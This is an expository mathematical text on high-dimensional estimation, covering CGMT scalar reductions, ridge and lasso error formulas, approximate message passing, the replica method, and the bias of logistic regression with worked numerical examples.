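The law of large numbers gives convergence at each fixed choice of the four variables, but this does not guarantee that the optimal values converge to the optimal value of the limiting problem. For example, a function that is zero on the interval from 0 to 1, except for a narrow dip to −1 near 1/m, tends to zero at every fixed point as m grows, but its minimum is always −1.

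Convex functions can't have such dips. Between two grid points, a convex function lies below the chord joining its values there and above the extension of the chord from a neighbouring pair of grid points. So if the random function is close to its limit on a fine enough grid, it is also close everywhere between the grid points. Pointwise convergence of convex functions on an open domain is therefore uniform on any closed, bounded set inside it, and the minimum over such a set converges.

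The optimum could still escape to infinity or to an edge, since τ_g and τ_h range over open half-lines. Thrampoulidis and colleagues deal with this one variable at a time. They optimise over τ_g, then β, then τ_h, and at each stage show that the limiting function tends to +∞ (or to −∞ where they maximise) as the variable grows, so the optimum stays in a bounded set. The edge α = 0 needs separate treatment because the domain stops there, but the proof only requires that the random cost at α = 0 not exceed its limit by much.

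### Least squares at δ = 2

With no penalty the two τ_h terms, −ατ_h/2 − αβ²/(2τ_h), have their maximum −αβ at τ_h = β. For ℓ(r) = ½r², the envelope is u²/(2(1 + τ)). Leaving out the constant that the theorem subtracts for the noise, the loss contributes

βτ_g/2 + δβ(α² + σ²)/(2(β + τ_g)).

Setting the derivative in τ_g to zero gives β + τ_g = √δ·√(α² + σ²). (This requires the right-hand side to exceed β, as it does at the solution.) Substituting back leaves two variables. For δ = 2 and σ = 1 the problem is

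min over α ≥ 0, max over β ≥ 0 of β(√2·√(α² + 1) − α) − β²/2.

For a given α, the best β is the expression in brackets, which is the cost d(α) from the previous section and equals 1 at α = 1. The derivative in α is β(√2·α/√(α² + 1) − 1), which is zero at α = 1 for every β. The saddle point is therefore α = β = 1, with value 1 − ½ = ½. Changing only β to 0.5 or 1.5 lowers the value to 0.375, and changing only α raises it. The other two variables, τ_g and τ_h, also equal 1 at the saddle point.

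We can again check the result against the residual sum of squares, which tends to σ²(δ − 1) = 1 when divided by p. Half of this limit is the training loss, which matches the value ½. The limit also equals β², as it should when u is the residual vector.

The theorem subtracts the loss at the true parameters, δσ²/2 = 1, so the value becomes −½. The value is negative because the fitted parameters have a lower training loss than the true ones. The mean squared residual is ½, although the noise variance is 1, and the expected squared error on a new observation is α² + σ² = 2.

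### A shorter route for squared loss

Squared loss with a penalty needs only two scalars. After choosing the direction of u, the loss contributes β√δ·√(α² + σ²) − β²/2 in the limit. Inside the square root, α² is the average of the wⱼ², so it already splits into coordinates. One application of the norm identity, to √(α² + σ²), then allows a minimisation over each wⱼ directly, without the slopes s. Malik and Hassibi carry out this version in full. With entries of A of variance 1/p, their scalar problem becomes

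max over β, min over τ of { √δ·β(τ + σ²/τ)/2 − β²/2 + E[ min over w of { √δ·βw²/(2τ) − βHw + λf(X₀ + w) } ] }.

Completing the square in w shows that the inner minimum is at

X₀ + w = prox_f(X₀ + τH/√δ; λτ/(√δ·β)), with τ² = α² + σ² at the saddle point.

In the auxiliary problem, each fitted coefficient is the penalty's proximal operator applied to the sum of the true coefficient and Gaussian noise of variance (α² + σ²)/δ. For the lasso, this operator is soft thresholding, which is why some fitted coefficients are exactly zero.

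Without a penalty, the proximal operator is the identity, so the error variance α² equals the noise variance (α² + σ²)/δ. Solving for α² gives α² = σ²/(δ − 1), as before.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds the penalty f(x) = ½x² to least squares. Let the true parameters have mean 0 and variance 1. Optimising over τ_g and τ_h as before gives

min over α, max over β of { β√δ·√(α² + σ²) − β²/2 − α√(β² + λ²) + λ(1 + α²)/2 }.

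At λ = 0 this is the least-squares problem. In general it has a closed-form solution. Let κ be the value of τ_g/β at the saddle point. Then

κ = [1 − δ − λ + √((δ + λ − 1)² + 4λ)]/(2λ),

α² = [δ(λκ)² + σ²(1 − λκ)²]/[δ − (1 − λκ)²].

For δ = 2 and σ = 1, the limiting errors are:

| λ | Squared error α² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.734 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 0.455 |
| 10 | 0.734 |
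| ∞ | 1 |

The best penalty is λ = 1, which reduces the error from 1 to √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. An infinite penalty sets every coefficient to zero, so the error equals the variance of the signal. The errors at λ and 1/λ are equal only because of these particular values of δ and σ.

At λ = 1 the saddle point is α ≈ 0.644, β ≈ 1.189, and the value of the scalar problem is exactly 1. A direct calculation also gives this value. The minimum of the ridge objective is ½yᵀ(I + AAᵀ)⁻¹y. Given A, the covariance of y is I + AAᵀ, so the mean of this minimum is n/2 in every dimension, or δ/2 = 1 after dividing by p.

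The two-scalar form helps explain why λ = 1 is best. The noise added to each coefficient has variance (0.414 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.707, and the proximal operator divides the noisy coefficient by 1.707. For a signal of variance 1 in noise of variance 0.707, dividing by 1 + 0.707 gives the smallest mean squared error of any linear shrinkage.

No other method does better when both signal and noise are Gaussian. The limiting minimum error over all estimators, linear or not, comes from Wu and Verdú (2011), in *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*. For a unit-variance Gaussian signal it is

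½[1 − σ² − δ + √((1 − δ)² + 2σ²(δ + 1) + σ⁴)],

and Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that ridge regression with the best λ attains it. At δ = 2 and σ = 1 it is again √2 − 1. In this Gaussian case there is a simple reason: ridge regression with λ = σ² computes the posterior mean of x₀, which minimises the mean squared error at any sample size.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues state the result for noise of any distribution with variance σ², which seems too broad. The ridge error depends on the noise only through its variance, but the minimum achievable error also depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose 90% of the noise entries are zero and the rest are Gaussian with variance 10, so that σ² is still 1. At δ = 2, the true x₀ satisfies about 1.8p of the 2p equations exactly, and with probability one, no other vector satisfies more than p of them. An exhaustive search, though infeasible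 at realistic sizes, would therefore find x₀ with no error, while the ridge error would still be 0.414.

### Constraints and the size of a cone

Sometimes one knows a constraint that the true parameters satisfy, such as a bound g(x) ≤ g(x₀) for some convex function g (unrelated to the Gaussian vector g above). In the lasso's constrained form, g is the sum of absolute values. Replacing the set of allowed errors with the cone K it generates gives a clean formula. This cone contains all directions in which one can move from x₀ without at first increasing g, extended to any length. For squared loss, the replacement becomes exact as the noise goes to zero. At larger noise levels, it allows errors that the original constraint rules out.

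The corresponding penalty is 0 inside the cone and infinite outside. Its Moreau envelope is a squared distance to the cone, and the expected envelope is F(c, τ) = c²(1 − D)/(2τ) (with a number D that belongs to the cone, not the function D of the theorem). Substituting this, the τ_h terms become −ατ_h/2 − αβ²D/(2τ_h), and their maximum is −αβ√D instead of −αβ. For squared loss the scalar problem is then

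min over α, max over β of β(√δ·√(α² + σ²) − α√D) − β²/2,

and its solution, for δ > D, is

α² = σ²D/(δ − D).

The number D measures how much room the cone K leaves for errors. The projection of a standard Gaussian vector in p dimensions onto K is the point of K nearest to that vector. The expected squared length of this projection is the cone's statistical dimension, a term from *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013), and D is the limit of the statistical dimension divided by p. If K is a k-dimensional subspace, the statistical dimension is k, and the formula reduces to the one for ordinary least squares with k free parameters. If K is the whole space, D = 1, and the formula gives σ²/(δ − 1) again.

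As an example of a cone that is not a subspace, suppose that all the true parameters are zero and we know only that none is negative. Projecting the Gaussian vector onto K replaces its negative entries with zero, so D = ½. At δ = 2 and σ = 1, knowing that no parameter is negative reduces the error from 1 to ⅓.

For a sparse x₀ with a share ρ of nonzero entries and the constraint on the sum of absolute values,

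D = min over t ≥ 0 of { ρ(1 + t²) + (1 − ρ)·E[max(|H| − t, 0)²] }.

With 10% nonzero entries, D reaches its minimum of about 0.33 at t ≈ 1.14. For σ = 1, the error is about 0.20 at δ = 2 and about 1.9 at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.5 there are half as many observations as parameters, so unconstrained least squares would have no unique solution.

The error grows without bound as δ falls to D. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that noiseless recovery has the same threshold. With a Gaussian matrix, minimising g subject to y = Ax finds x₀ with high probability when n exceeds the statistical dimension by a multiple of √p, and fails with high probability when n is below it by a similar margin.

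One might hope that a cleverer loss would improve on σ²D/(δ − D). For smooth noise densities Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive the lower bound

α² ≥ (D/(δ − D))·(1/I(Z)), where I(Z) = E[(d/dz log p_Z(Z))²]

is the Fisher information of the noise and p_Z its density. The bound assumes that the limiting error is not zero. For Gaussian noise 1/I(Z) = σ², so least squares is already the best loss. For logistic noise, 1/I(Z) is about 0.91σ², and no convex loss can beat least squares by more than 9%.

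In practice one rarely knows g(x₀). *Asymptotically Exact Error Analysis for the Generalized ℓ₂²-LASSO* (Thrampoulidis, Panahi and Hassibi, 2015) treats squared loss with a penalty instead, scaling the penalty with σ and letting the noise go to zero. The error again has the form σ²D/(δ − D), but D is now the normalised expected squared distance from a Gaussian vector to the set of slopes of the penalty at x₀, scaled by a factor that λ determines. The best λ minimises D, and the minimum is approximately the statistical dimension of the cone divided by p. At low noise, a well-tuned penalty therefore does about as well as knowing g(x₀).

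### How large the dimensions must be

Thrampoulidis and colleagues simulated problems of moderate size. With p = 768, they fitted least absolute deviations with a lasso penalty to sparse signals at δ = 0.7 and δ = 1.2, averaging five random draws for each λ. The averages lie very close to the predicted curves, as do those for Huber's loss under Cauchy noise with p = 1024.

Recovery thresholds appear at even smaller sizes. Amelunxen and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of sparsity and sample size at p = 100, and the line of 50% success almost coincides with the statistical dimension. But to guarantee 99% success, their theorem requires nearly 7√p more observations than the statistical dimension, or about 69 more at p = 100.

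Random-features regression fits a linear model to fixed random nonlinear functions of the inputs. Its structure is less regular, but it does not seem to require a much larger scalar problem. Bosch and colleagues reduce it to four scalars as well, optimized in alternating order (max, min, max, min), and report accurate predictions of the test error at finite sizes.

The error averaged over many datasets can be close to the limit even when the error on a single dataset is not. For unpenalised least squares with Gaussian noise, the mean error at δ = 2 and p = 100 is within about 1% of the limit, but the standard deviation between draws is roughly √(2δ/((δ − 1)p)) times the limit, or 20%. Reducing this to 5% takes about 1,600 parameters at δ = 2 and 8,800 at δ = 1.1. In the simulations with p = 768, averaging five draws would reduce the spread to about 3% for least squares at δ = 2.

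## What do the optimality conditions say, and why do other methods reach the same equations?

At a saddle point where all four scalars are positive, the derivative of D with respect to each scalar is zero. These four conditions are the stationary equations. Conversely, because D is convex-concave, any positive solution of these equations is a saddle point, so one can solve four equations instead of a min-max problem.

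### Four equations in four unknowns

We need the envelope's derivatives in u and τ. The derivative in u is (u − prox(u; τ))/τ. A small change in τ also moves the minimising v, but this has no first-order effect on the value, so the derivative in τ is −(u − prox(u; τ))²/(2τ²).

Put κ = τ_g/β and ν = τ_h/α, and write

R = prox_ℓ(αG + Z; κ) and X̂ = prox_f(X₀ + (β/ν)H; λ/ν).

The variable τ_g appears in D only through βτ_g/2 + δL(α, τ_g/β). Setting its derivative to zero gives

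β/2 − (δ/(2β))·E[(αG + Z − R)²]/κ² = 0,

which determines β². The other three derivatives take a little more algebra. Thrampoulidis and colleagues state the result in terms of envelope derivatives, and Bellec and Koriyama in terms of proximal operators:

- α² = E[(X̂ − X₀)²]
- β² = δ·E[(αG + Z − R)²]/κ²
- ν = δ·E[G(αG + Z − R)]/(ακ)
- κ = E[H(X̂ − X₀)]/β

### A noise level that depends on the error

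The equation for α extends the earlier description for squared loss to general losses. Each fitted coefficient behaves like the penalty's proximal operator applied to the true coefficient plus Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation is now ω = β/ν. But β and ν depend on α through R, so the noise level depends on the error it produces. The equations rarely have a closed-form solution because of this circularity.

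Stein's identity, E[G·h(G)] = E[h′(G)], makes the noise level easier to interpret. Writing e for the envelope of the loss with parameter κ, and primes for derivatives in its first argument, it turns the equation for ν into ν = δ·E[e″(αG + Z)]. Hence

ω² = (1/δ)·E[e′(αG + Z)²] / (E[e″(αG + Z)])².

This is Huber's classical formula V/δ, with the envelope in place of the loss and Z + αG in place of the noise Z. It gives the noise in each coefficient before shrinkage. Without a penalty there is no shrinkage, so X̂ is X₀ + ωH, α = ω, and the formula gives the error directly.

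The parameter κ has a concrete meaning too. Suppose we fit the model without observation i and then predict yᵢ. The fit is independent of aᵢ, so the prediction error behaves like αG + Z. Now put the observation back. The fit moves towards it, and the residual shrinks by about κ times the slope of the loss at the new residual R:

R = αG + Z − κℓ′(R).

This is the optimality condition for R = prox_ℓ(αG + Z; κ). El Karoui and colleagues used this kind of leave-one-out argument to derive their 2013 equations. In the ridge example with δ = 2 and σ = λ = 1, κ is about 0.414. The mean squared prediction error is 1.414, but the mean squared residual is 0.707, because each residual is the corresponding prediction error divided by 1.414.

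Applying Stein's identity to the equation for κ gives κν = E[X̂′], where X̂′ is the derivative of the penalty's proximal operator at its noisy input. This average is the fit's effective number of parameters divided by p. It is 1 without a penalty and about 0.586 in the ridge example. For the lasso, it is the fraction of coefficients that are nonzero.

### When the best error scale is zero

A convex function on α ≥ 0 can have its minimum at the edge, and there its slope need not be zero. It only has to be non-negative, since α cannot go below 0. The general optimality condition in α is therefore an inequality,

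(∂D/∂α)·(α − α\*) ≥ 0 for all α ≥ 0,

with the derivative taken at the saddle point. If α\* > 0, it forces the derivative to be zero. If α\* = 0, the slope can be strictly positive. The stationary equations then have no positive solution, although the min-max problem has a perfectly good one.

Least absolute deviations without a penalty is an example. Let δ = 2, and let 90% of the noise entries be zero and the rest come from any continuous distribution. For small α, put κ = kα. Each clean observation then contributes α·E[e(G; k)] to the expected envelope, where e is now the envelope of |r|, and each noisy one contributes −αk/2. The slope of the scalar cost at α = 0 is

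max over β, min over k of { β²k/2 − β + 2·(0.9·E[e(G; k)] − 0.1·k/2) },

which is about 0.17, at β ≈ 1.09 and k ≈ 0.92. The cost rises as soon as α leaves zero, so α\* = 0 and the limiting error is zero. This is the noise for which an exhaustive search would recover x₀. Least absolute deviations achieves a vanishing error with a linear program, while least squares has error σ². At smaller δ the slope at zero becomes negative, α\* moves into the interior, and the equations hold again.

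Showing that the four equations have a unique solution is enough to apply the error theorem, but Bellec and Koriyama stress that this strategy misses every case of perfect recovery. A program that searches for a positive root will also not find one in those cases.

### The lasso

For squared loss, prox_ℓ(u; κ) = u/(1 + κ), so the expectations involving R are explicit. The equations for β and ν become

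β(1 + κ) = √δ·√(α² + σ²) and ν(1 + κ) = δ.

Dividing one by the other recovers the noise variance of the two-scalar problem, ω² = (α² + σ²)/δ. Write soft(v; θ) for soft thresholding, here with threshold θ = λ/ν. Let q = Pr(|X₀ + ωH| > θ) be the limiting share of nonzero coefficients. Then κν = q, and ν = δ − νκ = δ − q. Two equations remain, for the noise level ω and the threshold θ:

ω² = (σ² + E[(soft(X₀ + ωH; θ) − X₀)²])/δ,

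λ = θ(δ − q).

The threshold is larger than λ/δ, and the gap widens as the lasso selects more coefficients. Since λ and θ are both positive, q must be below δ, so the lasso selects fewer coefficients than there are observations.

The boundary case cannot arise when σ > 0, because the noise variance ω² is at least σ²/δ and Gaussian noise exceeds any finite threshold with positive probability, so some error always remains. Thrampoulidis and colleagues extend this to general separable penalties with squared loss.

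*The LASSO risk for gaussian matrices* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) uses an example whose parameters, converted to variance 1/p, are δ = 0.64 and σ² = 0.128, with 12.8% of the true coefficients equal to ±1 and the rest zero. Choosing λ so that the threshold is twice the noise level gives λ ≈ 0.67, with the solution ω ≈ 0.605 and θ ≈ 1.21. About 8.6% of the fitted coefficients are then nonzero, and the squared error is about 0.106. Setting every coefficient to zero would give an error of 0.128, so the lasso gains rather little at this noise level and penalty.

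### Approximate message passing

Bayati and Montanari did not use a min-max theorem. They proved the lasso formula by analysing an algorithm.

A standard way to compute the lasso is iterative soft thresholding. From a current estimate xᵗ, compute the residual y − Axᵗ, take a step in the direction that reduces it, and threshold the result. Approximate message passing (AMP) adds one term to the residual:

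rᵗ = y − Axᵗ + (kₜ/n)·rᵗ⁻¹,

xᵗ⁺¹ = soft(xᵗ + Aᵀrᵗ/δ; θₜ),

where kₜ is the number of nonzero entries of xᵗ, and the algorithm starts from x⁰ = 0 and r⁰ = y.

To see what the extra term does, leave it out and expand the input to the thresholding step:

xᵗ + Aᵀ(y − Axᵗ)/δ = x₀ + (I − AᵀA/δ)(xᵗ − x₀) + Aᵀz/δ.

If xᵗ were independent of A, the middle term would add roughly Gaussian noise of variance αₜ²/δ to each coefficient, where αₜ² is the current squared error per parameter, and the last term would add variance σ²/δ. The input would then be the truth plus Gaussian noise of variance (αₜ² + σ²)/δ, as in the lasso equations. The first estimate, x⁰ = 0, is independent of A, but every later estimate depends on A. The correction term cancels the leading effect of this dependence.

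Donoho, Maleki and Montanari introduced the algorithm in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009). They started from a scheme that passes a separate message between every coefficient and every observation, so that an observation's own contribution does not return to it. This scheme requires updating np messages at each step. Keeping only the combined effect of the small differences between messages yields the correction, which physicists call the Onsager reaction term. Without this term, the algorithm reduces to iterative soft thresholding, which performs worse.

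With the correction in place, a scalar recursion called state evolution tracks the error:

ωₜ² = (σ² + αₜ²)/δ, αₜ₊₁² = E[(soft(X₀ + ωₜH; θₜ) − X₀)²].

Bayati and Montanari (2010) proved in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* that this recursion is exact in the limit for Gaussian matrices. In the numerical example, with each threshold set to twice the current noise level, the predicted squared error falls from 0.128 at the start to 0.108 after one step and 0.106 after two.

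If the recursion settles down, ωₜ and αₜ stop changing and state evolution becomes the lasso's equation for ω. The equation for θ comes from the algorithm itself. At a fixed point, the residual line gives r = (y − Ax)/(1 − k/n). The thresholding line holds exactly when Aᵀr/δ = θv, where v is a vector of slopes of Σⱼ|xⱼ| at x. Combining the two,

Aᵀ(y − Ax) = θ(δ − k/p)·v.

The lasso's optimality condition is Aᵀ(y − Ax) = λv. So a fixed point of AMP solves the lasso with λ = θ(δ − k/p), and k/p tends to q.

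This calculation does not prove that AMP reaches a fixed point. Most of the work in Bayati and Montanari's lasso paper is showing that the per-coefficient distance between xᵗ and the lasso solution vanishes as first the dimensions and then the number of iterations go to infinity. In *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing*, Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2021) regard the algorithm in this setting mainly as a tool for understanding the lasso rather than for computing it quickly, because the guarantees assume a Gaussian matrix.

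Miolane and Montanari (2018), in *The distribution of the Lasso*, later derived the same two equations through the CGMT. Their version gained something that the AMP proof lacked. The earlier theorem held for each λ fixed in advance, whereas theirs holds simultaneously for all λ in an interval, so it also covers a λ chosen from the data by cross-validation. Another way to see the effective noise in a fitted model is through the debiased lasso,

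x̂ + Aᵀ(y − Ax̂)/(δ − q).

Its entries are distributed approximately like the true coefficients plus independent Gaussian noise of variance ω². Thresholding them at θ gives x̂. Although the noisy coefficients in the scalar problem come from the proof, one can compute them from the data and an estimate of q.

### The replica method

Physicists developed a third route to study disordered magnets called spin glasses. It replaces the minimiser of a cost C(x) with a random x whose density is proportional to exp(−C(x)/T). This density concentrates on the minimiser as the temperature T goes to zero. One then needs the average, over A, of the logarithm of the density's normalising constant. This average is hard to compute directly, so one computes the average of the constant's k-th power for whole numbers k and extrapolates the answer to k = 0. Taking the k-th power amounts to studying k copies,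 or replicas, of the problem that share one matrix A.

Rangan, Fletcher and Goyal (2009), in *Asymptotic Analysis of MAP Estimation via the Replica Method*, applied this to penalised least squares. They list the steps they did not prove: the extrapolation, several exchanges of limits, and replica symmetry (the assumption that the optimum treats all copies alike). They had no general test for replica symmetry, so they relied on simulations. The method predicts that each estimated coefficient behaves like a scalar estimate in Gaussian noise, with one equation for the noise level and one for the threshold. For the lasso, these are the two equations above.

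Later proofs used the other methods. *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models* (2020) uses message passing to prove a general replica formula, conjectured by Yoshiyuki Kabashima, for convex separable losses and penalties. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) uses Gordon's inequality to bound the minimum objective value from below, then shows that an AMP algorithm built from the solution of the scalar problem attains the bound. Instead of convexity, the proof assumes a stability condition on the scalar solution, the same condition under which physicists expected replica symmetry to hold.

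### Why the answers agree

If two methods both compute the limiting risk correctly, they must agree on α. That does not explain why their other unknowns match, and on paper the systems can look very different. Luo and Tian (2022), in *Equivalence of state equations from different methods in High-dimensional Regression*, found explicit changes of variables between them. For unpenalised M-estimators, the leave-one-out equations are

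E[R′] = 1 − 1/δ and α² = δ·E[(αG + Z − R)²],

where R′ is the derivative of prox_ℓ(·; κ) at αG + Z. Setting κν = 1 and α = β/ν in the four stationary equations gives the same pair. For the lasso, their CGMT derivation produced six equations in six unknowns, which reduce to the two from message passing. They also match the CGMT and leave-one-out systems for logistic regression.

This still compares only the final equations. In June 2026 Malik and Hassibi connected the methods one step earlier, at the level of the vectors. They take squared loss with a separable penalty and compare the optimality conditions of the primary and auxiliary problems at a common solution. With variance 1/p, the primary problem requires

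u = y − Ax̂ and Aᵀu = λs,

where s is a vector of slopes of the penalty at x̂. Differentiating the auxiliary problem in the error w = x̂ − x₀ gives

ν̂w − β̂h + λs = 0, with ν̂ = gᵀu/(√p·‖w‖) and β̂ = ‖u‖/√p.

Now replace λs by Aᵀ(y − Ax̂) and divide by ν̂:

x̂ + Aᵀ(y − Ax̂)/ν̂ = x₀ + (β̂/ν̂)h.

For the lasso, ν̂ tends to δ − q, so the left side is the debiased lasso, which is also the input to AMP's thresholding step at its fixed point. The auxiliary vector h, which the CGMT introduced only for comparison, is therefore the noise in that input. Differentiating in u gives the corresponding result for the residuals, that AMP's corrected residual is approximately z + αg. The corrected residual is the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + κ = δ/(δ − q), a factor that follows from the derivation without being assumed.

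The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The first is that, for the given A, there are vectors g and h for which the auxiliary problem has exactly the same solution w and u as the primary problem. The CGMT guarantees only that the two solutions share properties such as their length. Choosing g and h to match a solution makes them depend on A, x₀ and z, yet Malik and Hassibi assume that they are independent standard Gaussian vectors and independent of x₀ and z. Where the penalty has corners, they also assume that both problems have the same slopes s at their solutions. Finally, the scalar problem must have a unique saddle point in the interior.

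Given the matching, the algebra is exact at every finite size, but the Gaussian behaviour of h is largely assumed. Malik and Hassibi suggest removing the matching assumptions by defining the debiased estimate from the primary problem alone, then proving that its entries are distributed like X₀ + ωH. The debiased result above already gives this for the lasso.

The comparison extends to general separable losses, where it recovers the fixed point of a generalised form of AMP. There, y − Ax̂ + κu equals z plus a multiple of g, with a coefficient that tends to α. This is again the leave-one-out prediction error, so g is the noise that the other observations' errors add to each prediction. The derivation covers only the algorithm's fixed points, not its path to them. It could be useful in practice for problems where the CGMT applies but no message-passing algorithm is known, because the auxiliary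 problem's optimality conditions suggest what the correction term should be.

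## How does the reduction change for classifiers?

In the linear model, the substitution w = x − x₀ turned the residual y − Ax into z − Aw, and the noise z did not depend on A. Classification has no such substitution. Suppose each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, with

Pr(yᵢ = 1) = Λ(aᵢᵀx₀), where Λ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the logistic model, and aᵢᵀx₀ is the log-odds of a positive label. Regularised logistic regression fits it by minimising

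Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢaᵢᵀx) + λ Σⱼ f(xⱼ), with ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)).

The matrix A now enters both directly and through the labels. The CGMT requires everything outside the bilinear term to be independent of the Gaussian matrix, so it does not apply to the problem as it stands.

### Splitting the features along the true direction

The labels depend on A only through the n numbers aᵢᵀx₀. Let v be the unit vector along x₀ and let γ = ‖x₀‖/√p be the signal strength, which is also the standard deviation of the log-odds. Write

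A = (Av)vᵀ + A⊥, with A⊥v = 0.

The vector Q = √p·Av has standard normal entries, and aᵢᵀx₀ = γQᵢ. Components of a Gaussian vector in perpendicular directions are independent, so A⊥ is independent of Q and therefore of the labels. Multiplying each row of A⊥ by its label only flips signs, which doesn't change the distribution. One can therefore hold Q and y fixed and apply the CGMT to A⊥ alone.

The candidate x splits in the same way, into m·x₀ plus a part x⊥ orthogonal to x₀, with ‖x⊥‖ = s√p. The number m enters as an extra minimised variable that the Gaussian matrix does not multiply. In the auxiliary problem the quantity yᵢaᵢᵀx, which is positive when x classifies observation i correctly, becomes

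mγyᵢQᵢ + s·gᵢ.

For linear regression, the corresponding expression was αG + Z. Here the term mγYQ, whose size depends on the fit, replaces the noise Z.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, a mostly experimental paper on language models, carry out this derivation for the squared penalty f(x) = ½x². Compactness is easy here. At x = 0 the objective equals n·log 2, so the minimiser satisfies λ‖x‖²/2 ≤ n·log 2, and the dual variables lie between 0 and 1 because they are slopes of the logistic loss (up to sign). The penalty has no preferred direction, so the best x⊥ simply points against h. In the notation used so far, the scalar problem is

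min over m, s ≥ 0, τ > 0, max over β ≥ 0 of { βτ/2 − βs + δ·E[e(mγYQ + sG; τ/β)] + λ(m²γ² + s²)/2 },

where e is the envelope of ℓ, Q and G are independent standard normal variables, and Y = 1 with probability Λ(γQ).

### Alignment, spread and classification error

Two numbers, m and s, now do the work of the single error scale α. The alignment m is the multiple of the truth that the fit contains, with m = 1 meaning no systematic over- or underestimation. The spread s is the size of everything else. Together they give the squared error,

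α² = (m − 1)²γ² + s².

Classification error depends on them differently. For a new observation the true log-odds are γQ and the fitted score is mγQ + sG, so the limiting error is

Pr(mγYQ + sG < 0) = E[Λ(γQ)·Φ(−mγQ/s) + Λ(−γQ)·Φ(mγQ/s)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Only the ratio mγ/s matters. Doubling every coefficient would change α² a great deal and leave every predicted label as it was. If the labels were exactly the signs of aᵢᵀx₀, with no randomness, the error would be arctan(s/(mγ))/π, the angle between the fit and the truth as a fraction of a half-turn.

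### The six equations of regularised logistic regression

Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, treated general separable convex penalties. Their scalar problem leads to six equations in six unknowns, which are easier to understand in groups.

The alignment m and the spread s describe the fit. The parameter κ belongs to the loss and has the same meaning as before: it sets how far an observation's score moves when the observation joins the training set. The other three, β, ν and ξ, describe the input to the penalty's proximal operator. Each fitted coefficient behaves like

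X̂ = prox_f((ξX₀ + βH)/ν; λ/ν).

In the linear model, the input was the true coefficient X₀ plus noise. For classifiers, X₀ is multiplied by ξ/ν, which generally differs from 1, so the fit can be biased even without a penalty.

Put T = mγYQ + sG and R = prox_ℓ(T; κ), and let R′ be the derivative of R with respect to T. Three of the equations involve only the penalty:

- γ²m = E[X₀X̂]
- m²γ² + s² = E[X̂²]
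- κ = E[HX̂]/β

The others involve only the loss:

- β² = δ·E[(T − R)²]/κ²
- ν = δ(1 − E[R′])/κ
- ξ = νm + δ·E[YQ(R − T)]/(κγ)

With the penalty f(x) = |x|, a fitted coefficient is nonzero when |ξX₀ + βH| exceeds λ. If the true coefficient is zero, this happens with probability Pr(|H| > λ/β), which is the limiting fraction of irrelevant features that are wrongly selected.

For the squared penalty the proximal operator only rescales its input. The penalty equations then give ξ = m/κ, β = s/κ and ν = 1/κ − λ, and three equations remain:

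- s² = δ·E[(T − R)²]
- E[R′] = 1 − (1 − λκ)/δ
- λκmγ = δ·E[YQ(R − T)]

Salehi and colleagues ran simulations with p = 250 and γ = 1, and the results, averaged over 100 trials, closely matched the predicted alignment, spread and squared error for both penalties.

Their theorem assumes that the six equations have a unique solution. They do not prove this, and report only that fixed-point iteration converged in their experiments. For the squared penalty with λ > 0, part of the uniqueness is easy to prove. The term λ(m²γ² + s²)/2 makes the scalar cost strictly convex in m and s, so all saddle points have the same m and s. This argument does not apply to the lasso penalty.

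### Maximum likelihood is biased

Setting λ = 0 gives maximum likelihood, which Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès had already analysed in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018). Textbooks teach that the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately unbiased, with a covariance given by the inverse Fisher information. Sur and Candès showed that both statements fail in the proportional regime. (The estimate also has to exist, which requires δ to be above a threshold that depends on γ.)

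With five observations per parameter (for example, n = 4000 and p = 800) and γ² = 5, the three equations give m ≈ 1.50, s ≈ 2.12 and κ ≈ 3.03. The fitted coefficients are on average 50% too large. Their variance around that inflated value is s² ≈ 4.5, while the Fisher information gives about 1.4.

The value of κ shows how strongly the model adjusts to fit its own training data. Suppose a model trained without a given observation would assign that observation's label a probability of 50%. Including the observation in the training set raises that probability to about 71%.

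Predictions on new data are badly overconfident as a result. Given a fitted score of 4, the true log-odds are normally distributed with mean 1.9 and variance 1.4. So when the predicted probability is 98%, the label is positive about 82% of the time, and when it is 88%, the label is positive about 68% of the time.

A penalty helps, but how much depends on the measure of error:

| Fit at δ = 5, γ² = 5 | m | s | Squared error α² | Classification error |
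|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (λ = 0) | 1.50 | 2.12 | 5.7 | 26.5% |
| Squared penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.3 | 26.0% |
| Squared penalty, λ → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 27.5% |
| True parameters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.5% |

Maximum likelihood has a larger squared error than setting every coefficient to zero. Setting λ = 1/γ² = 0.2, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with the right variance, cuts the squared error by more than a factor of four. But it lowers the classification error by only half a percentage point, because most of the error in the maximum-likelihood fit was in the length of the coefficient vector, which doesn't affect the predicted class.

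Salehi and colleagues note that dividing the estimate by m makes its error uncorrelated with the truth and leaves a squared error of s²/m², which is 2.0 in the example. This correction requires an estimate of γ, because m depends on γ. It cannot change any predicted label.

In the row for λ → ∞, both numbers tend to zero, but the ratio mγ/s tends to √δ·E[YQ]. This is about 1.41 here, compared with 1.58 for maximum likelihood and 1.68 for λ = 0.2. A very heavy penalty keeps the coefficients near zero, where the logistic loss is almost linear, so the fit points along Σᵢ yᵢaᵢ. When the classes are balanced, this is the direction from one class mean to the other.

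### The maximum-margin classifier

With enough features, some x classifies every training observation correctly. The logistic loss then has no minimiser, because scaling up such an x pushes the loss towards zero without reaching it. Gradient descent still settles on a direction, that of the maximum-margin classifier, which solves

max over ‖x‖ = √p of min over i of yᵢaᵢᵀx.

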